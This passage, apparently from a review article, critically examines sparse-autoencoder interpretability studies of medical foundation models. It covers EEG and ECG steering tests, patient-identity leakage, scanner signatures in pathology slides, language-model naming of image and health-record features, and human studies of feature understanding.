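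They call this "physical proof" of targeted manipulation, which is too strong. Clamping moves the representation towards the average of the normal group, so a working decoder should return a more normal spectrum. They do not report the spectrum after clamping 164 random features, which would be the informative comparison. The decoder also cannot show whether steering removed the epileptiform discharges found in most of the abnormal recordings, because their shape depends on phase.

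### The ECG test

Duan and Qiu test whether SAE features allow more selective changes than the ECG model's own coordinates. They work on the last layer and compare all 768 of its coordinates with a random 768 of the 6,144 SAE features. For each clinical measurement, they use training records to choose the five best coordinates or features and to find their average values in patients who score high on the measurement. They then move the five towards those averages until a linear readout of the measurement changes by a set amount, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. This amount is the same for both methods, so a weaker intervention cannot look more selective just because it changes less.

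The outcome is the typical change in readouts from other measurement families, divided by the change in the target. A value of 1 means these unrelated readouts typically changed as much as the target did.

| Model | Measurements that qualified (of 49) | Spillover, coordinates | Spillover, SAE features | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 5 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 40% |
| CSFM | 11 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 56% |
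| ECG-JEPA | 15 | 1.44 | 0.69 | 52% |
| HuBERT-ECG | 10 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 13% |
| ST-MEM | 10 | 1.68 | 0.74 | 56% |

SAE features did better than single coordinates in all five models, and every difference was statistically significant. This is the clearest advantage for SAE features in ECG-InterpBench, although single coordinates follow the measurements more closely. Both results can hold because a coordinate can track heart rate well and also contribute to the readouts of twenty other measurements.

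SAE features are still not very selective. Even in ECG-JEPA, unrelated readouts moved 69% as much as the target, and in HuBERT-ECG they moved more than the target. Some spillover is reasonable because many ECG measurements are physiologically linked, but the test does not show how much of the spillover these links explain.

The result also applies to few measurements. A measurement qualified only if the intervention could move its readout by at least 0.05 standard deviations with all three SAE seeds. None of ECG-FM's measurements qualified, and the other five models contributed 51 of a possible 245 model-measurement combinations. This selection may favour the SAE by removing measurements for which it had no effective features. On the other hand, each subset contained only an eighth of the SAE's 6,144 features, so the best one was usually missing. Testing all the features would be closer to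 how someone would use an SAE, but the numbers of candidates would no longer be equal.

### What a probe can show about the model

Both the EEG steering test and the ECG test measure changes in linear probes. Suppose a probe has weights $w$, and let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ its activation for one patient and $m_i$ the value to which it is clamped. Clamping a set of features $S$ changes the probe's output by

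$$\Delta\hat y = \sum_{i \in S} (m_i - z_i)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

In this formula, the result depends on the features' activations and the angles between their directions and the probe's weights, not on the EEG model's later layers. Clamping the features most aligned with an age direction will almost inevitably disturb an age probe, because the direction and the probe come from the same age labels. The effect on the off-target probe is more informative, because it shows whether the dictionary can separate two concepts.

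This test is useful to people who train their own predictors on a foundation model's last layer, because those predictors are also linear or nearly so and would inherit the separation it measures. But it does not show whether the model itself uses age to classify an EEG as abnormal. Showing that requires changing the features and running the rest of the network on them, as in the substitution test.

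*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) describes such an experiment, without SAEs. It covers 945 combinations of three fine-tuned models (CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM), five clinical tasks and 63 standard EEG measurements, such as the power in each frequency band. For each combination, the researchers found the layer from which a linear probe could best read the measurement. They then removed the directions correlated with that measurement, ran the remaining layers and recorded how much accuracy the model lost on the task.

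Probes could read the measurement in 847 combinations. Removing it significantly reduced accuracy in 648 of them, and by more than removing random directions did. In the other 199, nearly a quarter of the total, the test found no reliance on the measurement. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the measurement.

The figure of 648 probably overstates how many separate things the models use. Many EEG measurements are correlated, so removing one also removes parts of others. By this test, LaBraM relied on all 63 measurements to detect seizures, but it seems unlikely that it used each one separately. Random directions are also a lenient control, because they usually carry less variance than directions that follow a real EEG measurement. A fairer control would remove directions of equal variance.

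### Recognising the patient

A signal property that a model uses may identify the patient instead of the disease. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) examines this in LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE.

Lin and colleagues start with a dataset on chronic stress, with 70 recordings from 17 people. An earlier evaluation reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, but it allowed the same people to appear in both the training and the test data. Fourteen of the 17 had the same label in all their recordings, so a model that recognised the person could usually give the right answer without detecting stress. When Lin and colleagues put each person's recordings in either the training or the test data, but not both, the three models scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

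The split may not explain the whole gap. The 0.90 was the best result from four random seeds, the worst being 0.67, and Lin and colleagues used each model's standard training settings without tuning them to the dataset. But under their protocol, none of the three models showed any ability to detect stress in a new person.

They ran the same analysis on three other datasets. The identity column below shows how often a linear probe on the frozen model's output correctly identified the person from five seconds of EEG.

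| Dataset | People | Does the label vary within a person? | Accuracy on new people | Identity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | Yes | 0.69–0.76 | 71–99% |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 | Yes | 0.48–0.56 | 73–97% |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 | No | 0.75–0.81 | 91–99% |
| Chronic stress | 17 | Mostly not | 0.43–0.50 | 59–98% |

Differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the representation's variance as they would in random vectors. Fine-tuning on the clinical label increased the share of variance due to these differences by 10 to 63 percentage points across all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The share due to the label rose consistently only for mental arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, the two conditions for which earlier research had established an EEG marker.

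Some of what looks like identity may come from the recording session. The probe's training and test segments usually come from the same recordings, so the probe could be relying on where the electrodes were placed that day. Testing it on a recording from another day would separate the effect of the person from that of the session. For a clinical prediction, though, relying on the session is no better than relying on the person's identity.

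Lin and colleagues then erased identity by removing every direction along which people's average representations differ, which reduced the linear identity probe's accuracy to chance. Accuracy on mental arithmetic rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, because differences between people had been masking useful information. LaBraM reached 0.875, slightly above a simple classifier based on standard EEG measurements (0.847). The gain may be hard to obtain in a clinic, because the method resembles subtracting each person's average, which requires other recordings of the same patient. Erasure was also incomplete for REVE, since a nonlinear probe still identified the right person 56% of the time in the sleep-deprivation data.

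Erasing the differences between people doesn't help test for a representation of Alzheimer's disease. Each person is either a patient or a healthy control, so erasing those differences also erases the average difference between the two groups. The accuracy of 0.75 to 0.81 on new people could reflect the disease, or stable traits that happened to differ between the 36 patients and 29 controls. No analysis of this representation alone can show which. Larger and more varied groups would make a chance difference less likely, and recordings of the same people before and after they developed the disease would be better still.

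This problem is less severe in the study by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, who had 3,036 patients and kept them apart. But they did not test whether their abnormality features also identify individuals. Adding patient identity to the off-target concepts in the steering test would show whether an abnormality feature mostly detects a few people.

Lin and colleagues also found that some of the identity information comes from the smooth decline of EEG power with frequency, which is steeper in some people than in others. Removing this decline from the signal lowered the identity probe's accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points in LaBraM and CBraMod, but by at most 1.2 points in REVE, which must encode identity in some other way.

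### Altering the signal

Researchers can also test a model without an SAE, by changing the EEG itself and seeing how the model responds. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou, 2026) runs several such tests on five frozen models: REVE, LaBraM, BIOT, CSBrain and CBraMod.

One test uses phase-randomised recordings. These have nearly the same frequency spectrum as the originals and the same distribution of voltages, but their waves no longer line up in the same way, so sharp waveforms disappear. If a linear probe can distinguish the representations of real and randomised recordings, the model must encode more than the spectrum. REVE and LaBraM passed clearly. BIOT did only slightly better than a control that used the spectrum alone, and CSBrain and CBraMod did no better than the control.

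Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues attribute the spectral decoder's failure to recover phase to pretraining that discards the precise shape of waves, but REVE and LaBraM evidently retain some information about shape. Phase is harder to recover than shape because it also depends on timing. Moving a spike by 50 milliseconds leaves its shape unchanged but shifts the phase of its 10 Hz component by half a cycle, so a model could encode spikes well without encoding their phase. However, the randomised recordings also lose natural bursts of activity, so some of the models' success may come from detecting bursts.

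In another test, Avramidis and colleagues added an oscillation in one of four frequency bands and trained a probe to identify the band from the change in the representation. They set the strength of each oscillation relative to the power already in that band, and removed the size of the change before training the probe. REVE and LaBraM again did best, with their probes identifying the band from much weaker oscillations than the other models' probes.

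The strength of an edit matters just as much when researchers use altered signals to interpret SAE features. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, removed the alpha band (8–12 Hz) from EEGs and measured how much the firing rates of SAE features changed. The change was 7.33 times as large as when they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. Removing alpha also alters the signal more, because that band has much more power, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the features are especially sensitive to alpha. When they weakened the larger edit until both distorted the signal equally, the ratio fell to 1.42.

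The remaining preference for alpha was 1.81 for REVE, 1.41 for CBraMod and 1.02 for DINOv3, an image model that received the EEG as a picture. The result also depends on the definition of equal size. Dividing the original responses by the amount of spectral energy removed gave an average ratio of 0.28, so by that measure the features responded less to alpha. In unaltered recordings, features chosen for their response to alpha had an average absolute correlation of only 0.14 with alpha power, compared with 0.10 for other, similarly active features. These results do not justify calling any of them an "alpha feature".

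Avramidis and colleagues also tested whether a classifier uses the information a model encodes. They shuffled the codes for each electrode's position on the head, left the signals unchanged, and tested a frozen classifier that identifies which of four movements a person is imagining. LaBraM's representation changed by about 80% of its length, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 0.354 to 0.343, where guessing gives 0.25. Accuracy fell from 0.455 to 0.340 with REVE and from 0.440 to 0.337 with CSBrain. All three ended at about the same accuracy, which suggests that LaBraM's classifier was already making little use of electrode position.

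Their most clinical test adds two artificial seizure patterns to seizure-free EEG segments. A classifier trained on each model's representations should give a higher seizure probability when a pattern is added, and should respond less to pink noise of the same power. The last column is the average response to the two patterns minus the response to noise.

| Input to the classifier | Rhythmic seizure pattern | Spike-and-wave pattern | Pink noise | Difference |
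|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | +0.113 | +0.097 | −0.053 | +0.158 |
| BIOT | +0.069 | +0.053 | −0.014 | +0.076 |
| CSBrain | +0.114 | +0.053 | +0.044 | +0.040 |
| Spectrum only (no model) | +0.117 | +0.103 | +0.083 | +0.027 |
| CBraMod | +0.036 | +0.080 | +0.040 | +0.019 |
| LaBraM | +0.131 | +0.055 | +0.115 | −0.022 |

LaBraM did well with phase-randomised recordings and weak oscillations, but its seizure classifier responded to noise about as strongly as to seizures. Only REVE was clearly more specific than a classifier that used the spectrum alone. BIOT's standard error of 0.071 makes its result too uncertain to count. The data come from only four patients, so the ranking of the other models could easily change.

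The same waveforms could test individual SAE features. A feature claimed to detect spikes should respond more strongly to added spikes than to noise that distorts the signal equally, and this should hold in patients whose recordings were not used to choose the feature.

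## Naming features in medical images and health records

Software can compute measurements such as heart rate from an ECG, so researchers can check a feature against them. Chest X-rays and hospital records provide fewer such measurements, and researchers first have to decide what a feature means. They use four kinds of evidence to decide: correlation with labels, names written by a language model, overlap with marked regions of an image, and clinicians' judgement.

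### Correlation with labels

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and their reports. They computed the correlation $r_{ij}$ between each feature $i$ and each of 14 X-ray labels $j$. To see whether a feature follows one label or many, they turned its correlations into shares and computed their entropy:

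$$p_{ij} = \frac{|r_{ij}|}{\sum_k |r_{ik}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 bits if the feature correlates with only one label and 3.81 bits if it correlates equally with all 14. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with oedema (fluid in the lungs), 0.2 with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), 0.2 with an enlarged heart and zero with the other 11 labels. Its entropy is 1.37 bits, so its effective number of labels is 2^1.37, or about 2.6.

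SAE features averaged 2.25 bits and MedCLIP's own coordinates 2.38, or about 4.8 and 5.2 labels, so the SAE features are only slightly more selective. The score does not reflect how strong the correlations are. A feature with correlations of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02 would also score 1.37 bits, although it would barely correlate with any of the three labels.

Pathologists' slides allow a more precise comparison because researchers can count the cells in them. A count is better evidence than a yes/no label because a feature has to rise and fall with it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2025) found individual features that correlate strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes, two kinds of immune cell. They found no such features in a model trained on ordinary photographs, so the features probably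 depend on what the pathology model learned from tissue images.

Researchers can easily repeat a correlation test on new patients. The test can show that a feature carries information about a label, but not that the feature detects the labelled finding itself. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a feature that detects drains will correlate with collapsed lungs. The name of one MedSAE feature combines the two, describing a severe collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place".

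### Signatures of scanners and hospitals

Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and a model can learn to recognise these differences. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers than another, a feature that responds to that hospital's slides will also correlate with relapse.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to find and remove such features from a representation of prostate cancer slides. The slides come from a single centre, so the study tests differences in scanning and tissue preparation, not differences between hospitals. It includes paired images of 8,141 tissue samples under two conditions, A and B. Because both images in a pair show the same tissue, a classifier that tells A from B must rely on how the image was made.

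Researchers trained an SAE with 3,840 features on the output of H0-mini, a pathology model, and then trained a linear classifier to distinguish condition A from condition B. They ranked the features by their weights in this classifier, set the top ones to zero, and trained a second classifier on condition A to predict relapse within five years. The table shows this second classifier's AUROC on A and B and on four other conditions, such as thinner or thicker tissue sections.

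| Test images | Original representation | All SAE features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four other conditions | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

Removing 256 features hardly changes the result. Removing 3,500 raises the AUROC on the other conditions by 0.013 compared with using all the SAE features. Witte and colleagues attribute this to the removal of scanner information, but their ranking makes that doubtful. The ranking runs from the features that most strongly indicate B to those that most strongly indicate A, so removing the top 3,500 leaves the 340 most typical of A. Judging by their names, the four other conditions seem to be variants of A, so these remaining features could help there.

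A classifier with 340 inputs is also less likely to overfit than one with 3,840. Removing 3,500 features at random would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer inputs. Witte and colleagues compare their method with random removal on a different measure, the extent to which neighbouring slides in the representation share a relapse outcome rather than a scanning condition. Removing features according to their ranking improved this measure, while random removal changed it little until about 1,000 features were gone.

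The evidence that some features reflect the scanner is more convincing than the evidence that removing them helps. In a two-dimensional map of the sparse autoencoder's features, those with large weights for telling scanner A from scanner B lie mostly apart from those with large weights for predicting relapse. Researchers could use the same paired design to check any feature with a clinical name, by scanning the same tissue twice and seeing whether the feature's activation changes.

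### Names from a language model

Comparing features with labels can only confirm meanings that someone has already listed. A language model can propose new ones from the images that activate a feature most. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, using 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained SAEs on two frozen image models, BiomedParse, which was built for biomedical images, and the general-purpose DINOv3. As a control, they used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They trained 32 SAEs for each model, varying the number of features and how many could be active at once.

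The AUROC in the table measures how well a classifier recognises the anatomy in a slice. For the random model, the classifier uses SAE features instead of the full representation.

| Model | $R^2$ across SAEs | AUROC | Share of AUROC kept by ten features | Organ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | 87.8% | 0.036–0.394 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | 82.4% | 0.356–0.714 |
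| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | not reported | 0.038–0.202 |

The figure of 87.8% overstates how much performance the top ten features keep. They reach an AUROC of about 0.80, compared with 0.907 for the full BiomedParse representation, but guessing gives 0.50, which is already 55% of 0.907. Above that baseline, ten features keep 73% of BiomedParse's performance and 61% of DINOv3's, which is still a lot for ten numbers in place of more than a thousand.

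The random model is a useful control for reconstruction. The best SAE trained on it reached an $R^2$ of 0.915, higher than any SAE on DINOv3, although its features were of little use for recognising anatomy. Wesp and colleagues point out that an SAE can faithfully rebuild a representation that contains almost nothing of interest.

The organ score measures how consistently a feature responds to the same organs. To calculate it, take the ten slices that activate the feature most and multiply the average overlap between their sets of organs by a term that is higher when few organs appear. BiomedParse and DINOv3 recognise anatomy about equally well, but DINOv3's features score much higher. This is fairly direct evidence that two models with similar accuracy can have differently organised representations.

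The score has two weaknesses, however. A scan contains about 490 slices on average, and nothing in the formula requires the ten slices to come from different patients. Neighbouring slices of one patient would show nearly the same organs. The term for few organs also penalises features for crowded parts of the body. With 121 possible organ labels, a feature that fired only on slices showing the same 20 abdominal organs would score

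$$1 \times \left(1 - \frac{\log 20}{\log 121}\right) \approx 0.38$$

while a feature for slices showing a single organ would score 1. Some of DINOv3's lead could come from a preference for simpler slices.

#### How the judging worked

Wesp and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest organ scores from one SAE per model. For each feature, they chose five dissimilar images from the 20 that activated it most. They then used MedGemma, a medical language model from Google that also accepts images, to write a description based on these five images and details such as the scan type, the anatomy and the patient's age.

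A separate run of MedGemma then ranked five descriptions by how well they fitted the same images. One description was written for the feature being tested and four for other features. Random ranking would put the right description first 20% of the time, with an average rank of 3. MedGemma put it first for 83 of DINOv3's 100 features and 70 of BiomedParse's, with average ranks of 1.26 and 1.48.

The four other descriptions are the test's control. They show that the names are not interchangeable, but a vague name can still win against them. Suppose all descriptions fall evenly into ten groups, such as chest CT or knee MRI, and the judge recognises only the group. Each wrong description has a one in ten chance of belonging to the right group. If the judge guesses among those that do, it ranks the right one first with probability

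$$\frac{1 - 0.9^5}{5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.82$$

and the average rank is 1.2. These figures are close to DINOv3's results, so the test can't distinguish a precise name from a correct but very general one. Taking the four wrong descriptions from features that fire on the same body region would make it much more demanding.

The judge was also given the five images that the first run used to write the name. A name that fits those five may not fit others, and a wrong name passes if MedGemma misidentifies an organ in both runs. Wesp and colleagues left the random-weight model out of this test because its features lacked meaning by their other measures. It was worth including as a control, because features of randomised language models have scored about as well on automated interpretability as features of trained ones. The dataset also excludes abnormal cases, so the names describe anatomy and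 scan type rather than disease.

#### Testing a name on new patients

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, fixed the most important of these problems. Their study covers abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They trained SAEs on all three kinds of data and kept the 397 of 4,285 features that were associated with at least one later diagnosis under a strict significance threshold.

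The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro named each feature after being shown 20 cases that strongly activated it and 20 that did not. The contrast discourages names that would fit almost anyone. Gemini then received the name and 40 shuffled cases from new patients, was told that half of them activated the feature, and had to identify which ones. A name passed if at least 75% of the answers were right. Picking 20 of the 40 cases at random would pass about once in 500 attempts.

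Names passed for 88.6% of the report features and 52.5% of the image features. At two other hospital sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the report features' names passed. The figure for images is lower partly because the language model read the radiology reports and not the scans, so this method cannot name a feature that detects something radiologists rarely mention.

Renzulli and colleagues used a similar test for chest X-rays, in which MedGemma had to pick out the images that matched a name. It was right more than 70% of the time for 21 distinct names of SAE features, compared with two for MedCLIP's coordinates. This count favors the SAE, which had 16 times as many features as there were coordinates. A larger proportion of SAE features also scored highly, which is better evidence than the count. The SAE features also scored higher than a control that shuffled the names among them, which directly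 checks that the names matter.

### One finding spread over many features

Nine of the 21 names in MedSAE mention oedema, in combinations such as oedema with an enlarged heart or oedema with a pleural effusion. Each name may be accurate, but someone who wants to know how the model represents oedema would have to consider all nine features, and probably others without names. Entropy over labels cannot detect that one label is spread across several features, because it measures only how many labels each feature follows.

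*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* (2026), a workshop paper, calls the problem concept fragmentation. Its score is the effective number of features that each clinical concept uses. The abstract does not define "effective", but a standard choice applies the earlier entropy in the other direction. Let $q_{jc}$ be feature $j$'s share of the total activation for concept $c$. Then

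$$N_c = 2^{H_c}, \qquad H_c = -\sum_j q_{jc}\log_2 q_{jc}$$

If one feature carries all the activation for oedema, the effective number of features, $N_c$, is 1. If four features carry a quarter each, $N_c$ is 4. If one carries 70% and three others carry 10% each, the entropy is 1.36 bits and $N_c$ is 2.6, because the three minor features count for less.

Another common definition is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which can give a very different result. Suppose one feature carries half the activation for oedema and 1,000 others share the rest evenly. The entropy formula gives about 63 features, while the sum of squares gives about 4. A researcher reading only the first number would wrongly conclude that oedema has no main feature.

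The paper also proposes a training method, HARP, that reduces fragmentation. HARP takes medical terms from the radiology report that accompanies each X-ray and trains the SAE so that the features active on the image match those terms. The terms belong to UMLS, a large catalogue that links medical vocabularies. HARP arranges them in a curved space with much more room near its edge than at its centre, which suits a hierarchy with a few general terms and many specific ones.

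HARP lowered the fragmentation score from 76.9 to 22.3 on new X-rays from the collection used for training, without harming reconstruction. The same dictionary lowered the score on three other X-ray collections. Linear probes on its features improved on two of those collections and stayed about the same on the third.

The baseline for HARP was another method that used medical terms, not an ordinary SAE. It used flat geometry instead of curved space, and it matched terms to individual features instead of to all the features active on an image. A version with curved space but feature-by-feature matching did worse than the baseline, so the curved space alone did not cause the improvement. The abstract does not report results for matching whole images in flat space, which would show whether the curved space is needed.

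HARP's features track medical terms partly because they are trained to, so a good score is weaker evidence that the image model itself represents oedema in one place than it would be for an ordinary SAE. An ordinary SAE receives no medical terms, so if one of its features tracks oedema, that structure must come from the image model or the data. HARP's dictionary is more convenient for a radiologist who wants to inspect a prediction, although an effective number of 22 still leaves many features to inspect for each finding.

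### Overlap with marked regions

In images, researchers can also check where a feature responds. If a feature supposedly detects a pleural effusion, the pixels that drive it should lie where a radiologist has marked fluid. This check can expose errors that correlation misses. Some of the scanner features in EXPOSE fired on the background around the tissue, which contains no biological signal.

*RadPRISM* (2026) trains its model by splitting each chest X-ray report according to a list of findings that clinicians drew up in advance. The model produces a separate map for each finding, and the paper tests whether the maps show the correct locations. The maps also matched findings marked in images from another institution, which used a different vocabulary. A correct location is fairly strong evidence that the model isn't relying on shortcuts such as a scanner's signature or text in the corner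 of an image.

Location cannot distinguish findings that occur in the same place. Fluid at the base of a lung, the drain that removes it and the compressed lung tissue above it would all produce similar maps.

Even good evidence about which parts of an image a feature depends on can leave much about the feature unknown. One example is I87, a feature in Glyph that Holland and colleagues found was associated with 96 of the 141 later diagnoses they tested. They took 15 scans on which I87 was highly active, blanked out small cubes of the image and recorded how far its activation fell. The largest drops came from blanking out parts of the spleen, the liver, the first part of the small intestine and the veins that connect these organs. This test is more direct than a map of the model's attention because it changes the image and measures the feature's response.

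Feature I87 remains unidentified. It correlates with earlier gallbladder removal, but that did not explain its link to later disease. Of the 96 associations, 52 remained after adjustment for other features and for basic facts such as age and smoking. I87 may detect a real pattern that radiologists have no name for, or a mixture of several known ones.

### When features disagree with diagnosis codes

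Health records pose the same problem on a larger scale because their usual vocabulary is unreliable. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which groups diseases largely by organ system. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on a model of health records and used a language model to interpret the features. The features' groupings differed from the ICD's. They depended partly on how common a condition was, and some features appeared to match known syndromes that combine several conditions.

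A feature may group conditions differently from the ICD because it reflects a real clinical relationship or because it reflects something incidental, such as billing habits. For example, one feature might fire on diabetes, kidney failure and damage to the retina. The ICD puts these in separate chapters, but a doctor would recognise diabetes and its complications. Another feature might fire on three codes that one hospital tends to bill together. Both features differ from the ICD to the same extent, so the mismatch alone cannot show which one is clinically meaningful.

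The codes also contain errors. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) notes that records often include codes copied from earlier visits or added for billing, so it uses only the main code of each record, grouped into 17 broad chapters. The records in the first study come from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at one hospital in Boston. According to *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026), these records span 2008 to 2019 and use two versions of the ICD. A feature could therefore reflect the ICD version in use instead of the patient's condition.

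A feature may also combine two rare diseases simply because the model was trained on too few cases of each, since rare concepts tend to share directions.

*Probing Clinical Concepts* checks its features against ICD-based conditions in records held back from training. Agreement shows that the features carry real diagnostic information, but it cannot validate the parts that depart from the ICD. The study also uses activation patching, in which researchers copy a feature's activation from one run of the model into another. Patching measurably changed later features, which is evidence that the model uses the groupings internally. This does not show that the groupings are clinically meaningful, because a model can also use billing habits internally.

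The better test is whether, in patients from another hospital, a grouping predicts something that the codes do not. Holland and colleagues compared their features with groups of ICD codes as predictors of later disease. The table shows how many associations each produced at the original hospital and what share were replicated in new patients.

| Predictor | Associations found | Held up at the same hospital | Held up at another hospital |
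|---|---|---|---|
| Glyph features | 4,463 | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| ICD code groups, full history | 15,274 | 49.1% | 63.9% |

Glyph associations were more likely to hold up than code associations, and their typical effect was larger. But the codes produced so many more associations that more of them held up, about 7,500 compared with 3,100 for Glyph at the same hospital. Codes cover a patient's whole medical history, while the Glyph features come from abdominal scans, their reports and laboratory results. The later diagnoses are also ICD codes, so a habit of coding two conditions together could make one appear to predict the other.

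These results support treating some features as candidates for discovery, but not replacing the ICD with a model's groupings. A feature proposed as a new disease category should also reappear when someone retrains the SAE with another seed.

### Which studies asked clinicians

Clinicians could settle some of these questions, but few of the studies involved them in judging features.

| Study | Main evidence for a feature's meaning | Did clinicians judge the features? |
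|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | Names and rankings from a language model | No; they call it a key next step |
| Renzulli and colleagues | X-ray labels, names from a language model | No; they say it remains necessary |
| Witte and colleagues | Ability to distinguish scanning conditions | No; they leave it to future work |
| Holland and colleagues | Names tested on new patients, later diagnoses | Radiologists inspected selected features |
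| Le and colleagues | Cell counts | None mentioned in the abstract |
| *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation* | Terms from radiology reports | None mentioned in the abstract |
| *Probing Clinical Concepts* | Names from a language model, ICD codes, patching | None mentioned in the abstract |
| *RadPRISM* | Location in the image | Clinicians chose the concepts before training |

In Glyph, radiologists worked out what an image feature showed after the language model could not name it. The feature, called I76, was associated with later infections, including sepsis. Radiologists looked at scans that activated it and saw severely distended loops of bowel filled with fluid. The accompanying reports did not consistently mention this, so no method that relied on the reports could have found it. The link to infection is plausible, because earlier research had connected blocked bowels with bacteria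 escaping from the gut.

Expert review can mislead because people are good at finding a common theme in a handful of pictures. Distended bowel might also appear in many scans that do not activate I76, or the feature might respond to a subtler property of the scans that do. To check, researchers could mix scans that activate I76 with scans of similarly ill patients that do not. Several radiologists, unaware of which scans are which, would mark the ones with distended bowel. If the radiologists agreed with each other and their marks separated the two groups, the evidence for the name "distended bowel" would be much stronger than a set of top images can provide.

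## Asking people whether they understand the features

Someone who understands a feature should be able to predict where it will fire in an image they have never seen. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people can do this with features from six general-purpose vision models. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people recruited online.

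Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned from photographs that people had sorted into categories. The other four are foundation models about the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

Colin and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on each model's last layer and chose 559 varied photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday images. For each photograph and model, they took the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's output. The study therefore covers features that matter for classification rather than a random sample of the dictionary.

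### Why forced choices misled

Earlier studies used a forced choice. People saw some images that strongly activated a feature and some that barely did, then picked which of two new images would activate it. But people can answer by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn, a new picture of corn is probably the wrong answer, so people can pick the other image without knowing what the feature responds to.

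Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the feature's ranking, which carry almost no information about it. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

Zimmermann and colleagues had reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the measured baselines leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. But as a share of the improvement possible above each baseline, the two models are tied, at about 58% and 57%.

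### Pointing and describing

The new study replaces the forced choice with two tasks. In both, people first see nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, heatmaps showing where it activates in each photograph, and a computer-generated image that also strongly activates it.

In the first task, they click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to fire. A heatmap of that photograph serves as the answer key. Let $p$ be the share of its pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The score is

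$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature is active in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels have activations below the mean. If someone clicks on a pixel with a higher activation than 95% of the others, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.20 = 0.875$.

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, but random clicks can average less. On this heatmap, 80% of random clicks land below the mean and 20% land above it, scoring on average 0.25 and 0.75 respectively, so the expected score is 0.35. On a heatmap where half the pixels lie below the mean, it would be 0.50. People's guesses are also far from random, because they tend to click on the main object. The best baseline would be the scores of people who saw the photograph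 without any explanation, but the study doesn't report any.

In the second task, people write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. An image-text model scores how well the description fits the parts of the photographs where the feature fires (plausibility). A language model measures how similar different people's descriptions are (agreement).

| Model | Clicks (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
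|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are more meaningful than they look, because even unrelated descriptions score 0.19. Plausibility was scored with CLIP, which was also one of the six models under test, but ViT-B still beat every foundation model when six other models did the scoring.

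The evidence for ViT-S is weaker. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a second kind of heatmap, ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The test may also favour supervised models, because they learned human categories and all the photographs come from a collection organised by such categories.

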